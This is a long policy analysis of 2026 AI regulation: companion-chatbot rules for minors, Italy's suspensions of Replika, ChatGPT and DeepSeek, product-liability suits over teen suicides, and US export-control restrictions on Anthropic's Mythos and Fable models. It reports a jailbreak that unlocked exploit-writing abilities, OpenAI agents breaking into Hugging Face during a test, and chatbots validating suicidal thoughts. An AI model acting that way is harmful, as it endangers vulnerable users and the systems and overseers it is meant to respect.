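The GUARD Act would go further than California by barring minors from companion chatbots throughout the United States. It defines an AI companion as a chatbot designed to simulate friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. Providers would have to verify users' ages and refuse anyone under 18. They would have to tell adults at the start of each conversation that the chatbot is not human, and the chatbot could not pose as a doctor, therapist or lawyer.

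Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed the bill before approving it 22–0 on 30 April. The original bill required age checks for AI systems generally, but the amended version requires them only for companion chatbots. The committee also dropped a requirement for reminders every 30 minutes and softened a clause that would have made it a crime just to offer a chatbot that risked sexual conversation with minors.

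Other senators prefer to regulate how chatbots behave and what parents control. Ted Cruz, who supported the GUARD Act but wanted revisions, introduced a rival bill based on family accounts that parents manage. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, which would create a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control. A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or engage in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

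The Senate Commerce Committee advanced the Youth AI Privacy Act in August 2026, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. That month, the committee approved four bills to protect children online. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted a clash with a package that the House had already passed and that several senators had called "toothless". None of these bills could bind a company until both chambers agreed on a text.

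Unlike all of these, the People-First Chatbot Bill would protect users of every age. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay wrote it as a model bill, and legislators have introduced it in several states. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), in *People-First Chatbot Bill*, say that it does not outlaw chatbots. It would forbid companies to use conversations to target advertising, or to train models without consent. Providers would have to remind users every hour that they are talking to a chatbot, and assess the risks to users every month.

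The bill's strictest clause makes a provider liable for any injury that its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. Adults would keep their access and gain a right to compensation, so Mill's objection to compulsion has less force. They might still face higher prices or more cautious chatbots. "Provider" includes anyone who creates or distributes a chatbot, and a small organisation that could not bear the financial risk might withdraw.

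### Australia's code

Australia regulates chatbots through an industry code. Companies drafted the code, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, approved it and enforces it. The code covers many online services, including generative AI, and took effect for them in March 2026. A provider must assess the risk that its system will generate restricted material, including sexually explicit content, self-harm material and instructions for violence. If the risk is high, the provider must check users' ages and control access. If the risk is medium, the provider can choose between age limits and safeguards against harmful output.

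The age limit therefore depends on the content a chatbot can produce, whatever relationship it offers. A companion with reliable filters might not need an age limit even if users became very dependent on it, while a chatbot that writes explicit stories would need one even if it never acted as a friend. Fraser and colleagues note that the code has few rules about chatbots' relationships with users, but that the regulator could add some through its guidance on risk assessments. The code also requires distributors of models, such as Hugging Face, to bind their customers to Australian law and report on compliance.

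The measures have very different penalties.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Penalty or remedy | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | Operators of companion chatbots | Users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | In force since January 2026; rules for minors replaced by Adam's Law | California State Assembly |
| AB 1064, California | Companies offering companion chatbots to minors | None, as it never became law | Vetoed in October 2025 | California Legislature |
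| Adam's Law, California | Operators of companion chatbots | Up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence and $15,000 for intent; children can sue over actual harm | Signed in September 2026; main duties start in July 2027 | GovBuddy |
| SB 867, California | Makers and sellers of toys for under-16s | Same civil liability as SB 243 | Signed in September 2026; expires in January 2031 | GovBuddy |
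| New York's companion law | Operators of AI companions | Action by the Attorney General | In force since November 2025 | Fox Rothschild |
| GUARD Act, federal | Providers of AI companions | Criminal fine of $250,000 per offence | Approved in committee in April 2026; awaiting the full Senate | Newsmax |
| People-First Chatbot Bill | Anyone who creates or distributes a chatbot | $5,000 per privacy violation; liability for injury without fault | Introduced in several states | Winters and colleagues |
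| Australia's code | Online services, including AI, and distributors of models | Up to AUD 49.9 million | In force since March 2026 | Fraser and colleagues |

Lawyers disagree about whether victims can sue under New York's law. Fraser and colleagues write that they can, but Fox Rothschild describes a private right to sue only in California.

### Italy's orders against Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

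Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has stopped chatbot services for everyone in the country, including adults. European privacy law lets it order a company to stop processing personal data. A hosted chatbot must process what its users type to answer them, so a company can obey such an order only by closing the service to users in Italy.

The Garante first did this in February 2023, to the companion app Replika. It said the app had no real age check, gave sexually inappropriate replies to minors and posed risks to emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Replika's American developer, Luka, €5 million after finding that the company had lacked a legal basis for processing users' data and still had no adequate age check.

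In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT, shortly after a leak of some users' data. It objected that OpenAI did not properly inform people about the use of their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy. The Garante then published conditions for restoring access, and the service resumed after about four weeks with a clearer privacy notice, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and a question about age. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

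A 2023 study of Italy's ChatGPT ban by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Interest in tools for evading internet blocks rose, and some of the people the order was meant to protect got around it.

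In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its models, so Italians could still use the models through another host or on their own machines.

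The Garante argued that companies were using people's data unlawfully and had not told them enough. It did not claim to know better than adults whether they should talk to a chatbot, so its position is closer to soft paternalism. The ChatGPT case also shows that a suspension can end quickly when the company wants to return and the authority publishes clear conditions. An order has much less influence on a company that denies the authority's power over it.

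### Lawsuits as a limit on supply

Lawsuits usually follow an injury, but companies change or withdraw products to avoid further suits. Most suits over chatbots rely on product liability, the law that makes producers pay for injuries caused by defective products. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove that the producer was careless.

A design defect is a danger in the product as the producer planned it. Courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. For a chatbot, the alternative might end role-play when a user mentions suicide. A failure to warn means the producer knew, or should have known, of a risk and did not tell the user. Many claimants also allege negligence, which requires them to show that the company did not take reasonable care.

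Adam Raine's parents combined these theories when they sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over months and gave him information about methods. In its answer to the suit, OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Standard's *California enacts new curbs on social media for children* reports that the company has also acknowledged that its safeguards become "less reliable" in long exchanges. That admission is relevant to both the design and warning claims, but it does not establish what caused the death. When Adam's Law passed, the Los Angeles Times was still reporting the parents' account as an allegation.

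Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, had sued Character.AI's developer in 2024 on almost the same grounds. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations, and did not decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury determined whether the design was defective or caused the death.

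States have also begun to sue. Florida brought a case against OpenAI in June 2026, and Kentucky's attorney general had already sued a companion-chatbot company for allegedly failing to protect minors. A state can seek changes to a product that one family's claim for damages might not bring about.

Causation is the hardest thing for claimants to prove. A person in crisis usually has several troubles at once, and a transcript can show what a chatbot wrote but not what would have happened otherwise. Fraser and colleagues treat the deaths as warnings that reveal plausible mechanisms of harm, but accept that these cases do not establish a general causal link. A court decides the narrower question of whether a particular product caused a particular person's injury, and it can examine evidence about that person that no survey contains.

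Companies have changed their chatbots without waiting for court rulings. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, from the American open-internet advocacy group Public Knowledge, reports that Character.AI gave users under 18 a more restrictive model after Garcia sued. From 25 November 2025, the company stopped letting them hold open-ended conversations. OpenAI also made ChatGPT more restrictive after Raine's death, then announced in October 2025 that it could safely relax most of those restrictions. The threat of liability can therefore lead a company to withdraw a service from a whole age group without legislation.

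The AI LEAD Act, a bill from senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would create a federal right to bring product liability claims over AI systems. According to Public Knowledge, a developer whose system caused harm would have to prove that it had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. Developers would also have to warn of foreseeable risks, and the law would presume that risks are not obvious to users under 18. Companies that deploy someone else's model would be liable only if they substantially altered it without authorisation or deliberately misused it. The People-First Chatbot Bill would go further and hold producers liable even when they took all reasonable care.

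Public Knowledge doubts that new liability law is necessary, because existing law may already cover these injuries, and warns that it could hurt small developers. As a made-up example, suppose a company pays one $10 million claim for every 20 million users. That is 50 cents per user, which a large company can add to its prices. A three-person team that released a model for free couldn't do that, and a single claim would ruin it, even if someone else had turned the model into a companion. Supporters can reply that injured users need compensation whoever built the chatbot, and that a developer who can't pay for serious harm may be releasing something too dangerous. That argument is stronger for a polished app with millions of users than for a general model that others adapt.

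### What age checks cost

How much an age limit burdens adults depends on how companies check ages. Under the GUARD Act, companies could ask for a government ID or rely on information that a bank, operating system or app store already holds. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, opposed the bill partly because it feared large-scale collection of identity documents. U.S. Senator Alex Padilla voted for it but worried about data security. A breach could be especially harmful because it might connect a person's name with what they had told a chatbot about their health or marriage.

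Some age checks reveal less about the user. Under Adam's Law, a chatbot operator normally receives only an age bracket from the user's device and need not see an ID. But the bracket can be wrong if the information behind it is wrong or a child borrows a parent's phone. OpenAI estimates age with software and lets adults it misjudges verify their age. If a hypothetical service had a million users, a tenth of them minors, and its software judged 95% of each group correctly, it would miss 5,000 minors and treat 45,000 adults as minors. Almost a third of the restricted accounts would then belong to adults, who would have to prove their age or accept the child's version.

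The other main objection concerns teenagers who need help. Public Knowledge argues that broad age limits would deprive minors of the educational and expressive benefits of chatbots, and would let companies neglect safety as long as they kept children out. Chatbots can harm adults too. Fraser and colleagues cite a Belgian father who died after a companion chatbot reinforced his suicidal thoughts. A 15-year-old who is afraid to talk to her parents may also say less to a chatbot that could alert them. Adam's Law partly allows for this. An operator may connect a child in danger to a crisis helpline without notifying a parent, and need not notify a parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child. Chatbots may still inform children about abuse and neglect. But if a child dies or seriously harms herself because of the conversations, the operator must notify a parent where practicable.

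Fraser and colleagues reply that barring minors from companion chatbots is less serious than barring them from social media. They say the rules they compared still allow access to safer systems, and that fewer teenagers depend on the chatbots than on social media. They accept that some children will lose a chatbot they rely on, and ask companies to introduce restrictions gradually and with notice.

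The reply works better for some measures than for others. Australia's code lets a medium-risk service keep its teenage users if it adds safeguards, and Adam's Law lets any operator admit them under certain conditions. The GUARD Act doesn't give companion chatbots a similar option, and its definition includes products designed for therapeutic communication, so even a carefully tested support chatbot for teenagers might fall under the ban. Teenagers may still be able to use general-purpose chatbots for comfort, but these may have fewer safeguards than a dedicated service could offer.

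## How the US government held back hosted models in 2026

The chatbot laws protect users from a product they have chosen, whereas the US federal government restricted access to hosted AI models in 2026 mainly to keep hacking tools away from foreign militaries and intelligence services. It did so without a new law from Congress. Between June and December the administration used an executive order, a letter to one company, an informal request to another and a voluntary pledge.

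### Developers restricted their own models first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic supplied it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws in their systems before attackers had a tool as good. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak.

Anthropic later released a public version, Fable 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards that limit certain cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 lacks some of them and was available to far fewer customers. Because the safeguards separate the two products, a way round them, known as a jailbreak, could give any Fable user some of the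 abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for approved organisations.

Restricting access in this way protects people who own or rely on vulnerable software. It also means that security researchers and small firms the developer does not select must defend their systems with weaker tools. They can ask the developer to reconsider, but it has no legal duty to treat applicants equally.

### The executive order of 2 June

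In late May, the White House abruptly postponed signing an order on frontier models after it had already invited top AI executives (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). President Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer passed it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

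Executive Order 14409 gave several departments 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Developers could ask whether a model in development counted as a covered frontier model, and could work with officials to choose the trusted partners who would receive it early. The 30-day period comes before those partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long they may have it before public release, so a developer that follows the whole procedure could wait much longer than a month to release a model publicly.

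The order's clause against mandatory licensing, which its supporters can fairly cite, gives developers little protection. In the text published in the Federal Register, the clause applies only to its own section. The order also preserves the powers that other laws give to departments, so a department that could already demand a licence under export law could still do so. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court.

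### The letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department did so ten days later. US export controls usually work through published rules and lists, which apply to every company and set out which goods, software and technology need a licence, and for which destinations. The department can also send one company an "is informed" letter, telling it that particular transactions need a licence because of a specific danger. The letter binds the recipient at once but does not restrict a competitor with a similar product.

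Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that Anthropic received on 12 June. According to Mayer Brown, it required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

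The danger was a reported jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. According to public reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company told senior officials that researchers had found the method, which gave access to abilities such as finding previously unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them. According to Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position.

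Export law could already treat showing controlled technical information to a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export to the colleague's country, known as a deemed export. The letter extended this idea to people who merely used a model. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those who worked in the United States.

Mayer Brown regards this as a new reading of the law, for several reasons. A foreign employee who studies a controlled design learns how to make something, whereas a Fable user receives only the model's answers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress have proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote use, which suggests that they think it lacks that power now. The legal definition of technology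 covers information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify one.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the risk provision concerns particular countries, and the letter applied equally to people from China and Canada. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing partly that it exceeded the department's powers.

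### Why a rule about foreigners shut out every customer

Suppose an accounting firm in Ohio has 40 employees, one of them a Canadian citizen. They all send questions to Fable 5 through an internal program that uses one Anthropic account. Anthropic can see that the requests come from an American company, but not who typed them. If it answered a request from the Canadian, it would violate the letter. It could avoid this only by getting the firm to separate its staff by nationality or by refusing to serve the firm.

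Anthropic had no time to sort out cases like this. Greenberg Traurig adds that some programs send requests to a model automatically, and that a company might not know which model its software was using. The firm advised customers to trace every connection to the two models and disable or redirect it. With months to prepare, Anthropic could have checked nationality, much as a bank checks identity. But it would have had to collect identity documents, which would have reduced customers' privacy in much the same way as strict age checks.

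So Anthropic turned off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### A partial release, then new terms

Lutnick's letter of 26 June let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It also covered their foreign employees, so the organisations did not have to separate staff by nationality. Anthropic's foreign employees could use the model again too. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government approved more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States.

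The product with fewer safeguards thus came back before the one with more. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who had access, since it knew the organisations on the list but anyone could open a Fable account. But this order left the general public without access to a model that Anthropic had designed for them, while government-approved organisations could use the more powerful version.

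On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Reuters saw the letter that set out the terms. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

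Anthropic went further in its own announcement, promising to let federal authorities test new frontier models before release, according to Bove. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity and a shared response plan. Such a scale could have helped in June, when the company and the government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was.

### OpenAI's limited launch

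OpenAI had planned to make its GPT-5.6 models widely available on 26 June, but instead offered them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it was doing this at the government's request, in an announcement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change bad news for users and said the process was not quite what OpenAI considered optimal.

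OpenAI presented the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch.

No known letter obliged OpenAI to wait. Its users also suffered less disruption than Anthropic's, because they had not yet built their work around the new product. But OpenAI received the request two weeks after the Commerce Department had shut down a competitor's models. The order's framework for voluntary reviews did not yet exist, so OpenAI's managers could not look up what the government was entitled to ask, or for how long.

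### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this but gave no details of the contents. The White House briefed selected companies on 4 August. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that even the big developers had not seen the details before that day, although people expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

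Smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent from the discussions. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in a letter to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). In October, with the framework still unpublished, Conner noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether a participating developer could also share a model with a foreign government.

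There is a good argument for keeping the government's classified hacking tests secret, because publishing them could show attackers which skills it worries about or let developers train their models to score below the threshold. But the government could publish how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a developer can object, since none of that would reveal the test questions.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

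President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. The companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. It followed a summer of security incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI's AI agents carried out during a test. The accord therefore covers what models do while companies build and run them, and sets no conditions on release.

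Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misused AI. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that protects American consumers, which suggests that users gained little from the accord.

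Even the accord's signatories differed in their opinions of it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a start, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that the companies and the government were still discussing how to address the risks. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of the accord's steps. It quotes Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubted that the country should put so much faith in self-policing. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought that the accord balanced regulation against the freedom needed for innovation. The accord left open whether its steps would become law.

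The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December its members met the signatories of the AI accord to set dates. According to the White House statement quoted in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026), a Reuters report, each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. For 31 January 2027, the companies "committed to having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls", and would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

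According to a longer passage of the statement printed in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the companies also agreed to announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. These controls would monitor models in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, so that the models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. The dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but the accord remains nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company could also meet the January deadline with weak standards.

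### Whether this amounts to licensing

Licensing makes release or service unlawful without approval, and the five measures come close to that definition in very different degrees.

| Measure | What the developer had to do | Consequence of refusing | Whom it was meant to protect | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' restricted access programmes | Nothing, as the developer decided | None | Owners and users of vulnerable software | Defenders whom the company did not select |
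| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing, though it could offer up to 30 days of access | None in the order | Government systems and critical infrastructure | Developers that took part, and their waiting customers |
| Letter to Anthropic | Get a licence before giving any foreign person access | Penalties under export law | The state, against foreign military intelligence | Anthropic and all users of the two models |
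| Request to OpenAI | Nothing by law | None stated | The state and possible victims of hacking | OpenAI and the public, for 12 days |
| September accord | Set up controls and audits | None announced | People and organisations that a model might harm | The signatories |

The letter to Anthropic plainly imposed a licence requirement, though it applied to one company, only after release, and formally covered only foreigners. The order and the accord do not meet the definition. The request to OpenAI is harder to classify, because the law did not require approval but the company waited for it.

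Adam Conner made the main case for calling the whole arrangement licensing, first in August for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and again in October. He concedes that no single step creates a licensing system, but argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. On this view, the June letter threatened every other developer, and OpenAI's compliance was voluntary in name only.

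The administration says that reviews are voluntary and that the letter responded to a particular security risk. It withdrew the letter once Anthropic agreed to reduce that risk. Officials regarded the danger as serious. Sobhan reports that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The administration can also point out that most developers have never needed approval, and that a true licensing system would require every developer whose model met the threshold to apply.

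The companies' statements support neither side strongly. Anthropic disputed the letter in June, then said it hoped its cooperation would become the basis for industry-wide rules. OpenAI complained about the process but took part in it. Both had reasons to avoid a public fight. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public and that the government's ability to switch off its models at will could deter investors.

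The best test of whether the review is voluntary would be how the government treats a developer that refuses it. Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the letter, as "voluntarily" suggests, his refusal led to compulsion within weeks at most. But Fable was already on sale and had a reported flaw. Nobody yet knows whether the government would act against a developer that skipped the review and released a model with no known jailbreak. For now, the review is best described as voluntary but backed by a licensing power that the government has used once. Developers may reasonably treat it as compulsory, since they can't predict when the government would use that power again.

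An open licensing system would in some respects be easier on AI companies, because applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and challenge a refusal. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional veto.

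### Political favour and the advantage of size

A power without published criteria is easy to abuse, because outsiders can't check decisions against a rule. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, which would give one party better campaign tools. An administration could also hold back a model while allowing a competitor that the president's family had invested in, or demand political changes to a model's answers before allowing its release.

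These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank often opposes the administration. Still, Anthropic's history with the government gives some reason for concern. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. They were still in court over the designation when the think tank published its analysis in August. An official who wanted to punish Anthropic could easily have used the June letter to do it.

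Other facts count against that explanation. The warning about the jailbreak came from another company, the controls lasted less than three weeks, and OpenAI, which had better relations with the administration, also had to delay a launch. But the warning would itself raise concern if the company that gave it competes with Anthropic, and public accounts do not establish whether it does. The department could reduce much of the suspicion by publishing its evidence, at least once the flaw no longer posed a danger. The courts can also check the department's actions through the Legion case and possible constitutional challenges.

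The complaint about large firms has stronger evidence behind it. Big developers were briefed on the framework, but most small ones were not. Semafor observed that a company without the briefing would have to decide whether to join a programme it had not read about. A large developer that knows the timetable can plan its launch around the review, while a start-up might have to hold back a finished model and pay its staff for a month without income. Anthropic's plan to set jailbreak standards with three of the largest technology companies could add to this advantage, even if the standards are good.

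The order mostly burdens the leading AI companies, because it covers only models whose hacking skills pass a threshold, and few small companies can afford to train one. The review also appears not to cover open-weight models. Firms whose models are just below the threshold are probably at the greatest disadvantage, because they can't find out how close they are without approaching the government.

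### What users gained and lost in 18 days

While the letter was in force, from 12 to 30 June, every Fable user lost the model, wherever they lived and whatever they used it for. People who only wanted help with an essay could switch to Opus 4.8 and may have noticed little difference. Businesses that had built Fable into their own software had more work to do. Greenberg Traurig warned them that even switching to another Anthropic model might require new checks of accuracy, data handling and promises to their own customers. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their networks lost it for two weeks, including those later put on the approved list.

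Foreign customers also learned that the US government could cut off their access to American models overnight. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI. The concern could outlast the interruption, because European hospitals and banks have to consider the same risk each time they choose an American model.

Any benefit to users was indirect. The letter did nothing about bad advice or dependence, and was not meant to. If foreign intelligence services had been about to use the jailbreak, the shutdown might have spared Fable's users an attack on their hospitals or banks. But the public accounts describe a method that researchers demonstrated, and do not show that anyone used it in an attack or that the shutdown prevented one. Other capable models also remained on sale, which limits what the shutdown can have achieved.

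Some effects continued after 30 June. Testing before release may find the next jailbreak before a model has customers, which would spare users another sudden withdrawal. But Anthropic now has to report malicious activity to the government, so officials may see some customers' conversations. This reporting helps people whom hackers would otherwise have attacked, but it may harm security researchers whose legitimate work looks suspicious.

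## Laws and bills that make release depend on permission

The Commerce Department used export law to cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026 because Congress had passed no statute on frontier models. Members of Congress have proposed several, but none had become law by December 2026. Supporters would have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The mildest of these laws and bills require developers to publish a safety plan. Others add an outside audit, a government review before release, or an approval that the government can withhold. The strictest proposal would require a licence to run an AI company. Legislators also have to decide what happens when the authority does not answer. If silence counts as consent, a slow agency delays the developer by a few weeks, but otherwise the delay has the same effect as a refusal.

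### State laws on safety plans and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days.

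No official examines the model before release, so users don't wait for it and the cost falls on a handful of large developers. The public gets information and a way to punish a developer that breaks its own safety plan, but the law sets no minimum level of safety that the plan must meet.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would replace this rule with duties close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that Illinois legislators passed their own frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before a federal draft appeared in June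 2026. SB 315 adds outside audits to the duty to publish.

California had tried a stricter rule in 2024. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. It would also have required yearly audits and the ability to shut down every copy the developer controlled. The developer would have judged the risk itself and been accountable to the Attorney General if it judged badly. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models by cost and computing power regardless of how people used them, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

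### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill grew out of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, an idea that had already brought Trahan considerable criticism, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

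The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same 10^26 threshold as California and places more requirements on larger developers. All developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of release and tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours about critical incidents, such as the theft of weights. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and pay an independent auditor to check each year that it has followed the plan. Such a developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file naming its main owners. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the bill gives the department no grounds for refusing a complete and truthful statement.

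The heaviest duties apply to developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They must hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to report at least every six months. Unlike an ordinary auditor, who checks whether the developer followed its plan, the verifier judges whether the plan is good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

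That test may be easier to pass than it sounds. If a verifier thinks a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, the expected loss is ten lives, or $100 million if each life counts as $10 million. A model with expected benefits of $2 billion would pass easily. A verifier who gave extra weight to the worst outcomes could fail the same model, and the definition does not specify which approach is right. There is also no record of past attacks from which to estimate the one-in-a-thousand probability.

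The verifier can recommend corrections but cannot veto a release. The developer replies within 14 days, and the verifier gives an opinion on the reply a week later. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting the advice, though later regulations might make some corrections compulsory. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct. That may attract firms to the work, but victims would lose a possible source of compensation.

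### Emergency orders and kill switches

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict any frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, whether or not it had been released. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The department would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip both steps if the danger was too close to wait.

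The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have another 30 days to hold it and decide. The department would have to show its evidence. A provisional order would expire within 45 days unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew the final order based on new findings. Courts could review a final order, but before one was issued they could hear only constitutional objections.

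The June letter applied to Anthropic's models for 18 days. Under the bill's timetable, that period could have ended before a court was able to review whether the order was reasonable. Anthropic would still have gained a right to written reasons and to the evidence, and the department could have restricted only some users or uses. The bill also makes these orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter was based on the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, so a future administration could argue that a similar letter falls outside the bill.

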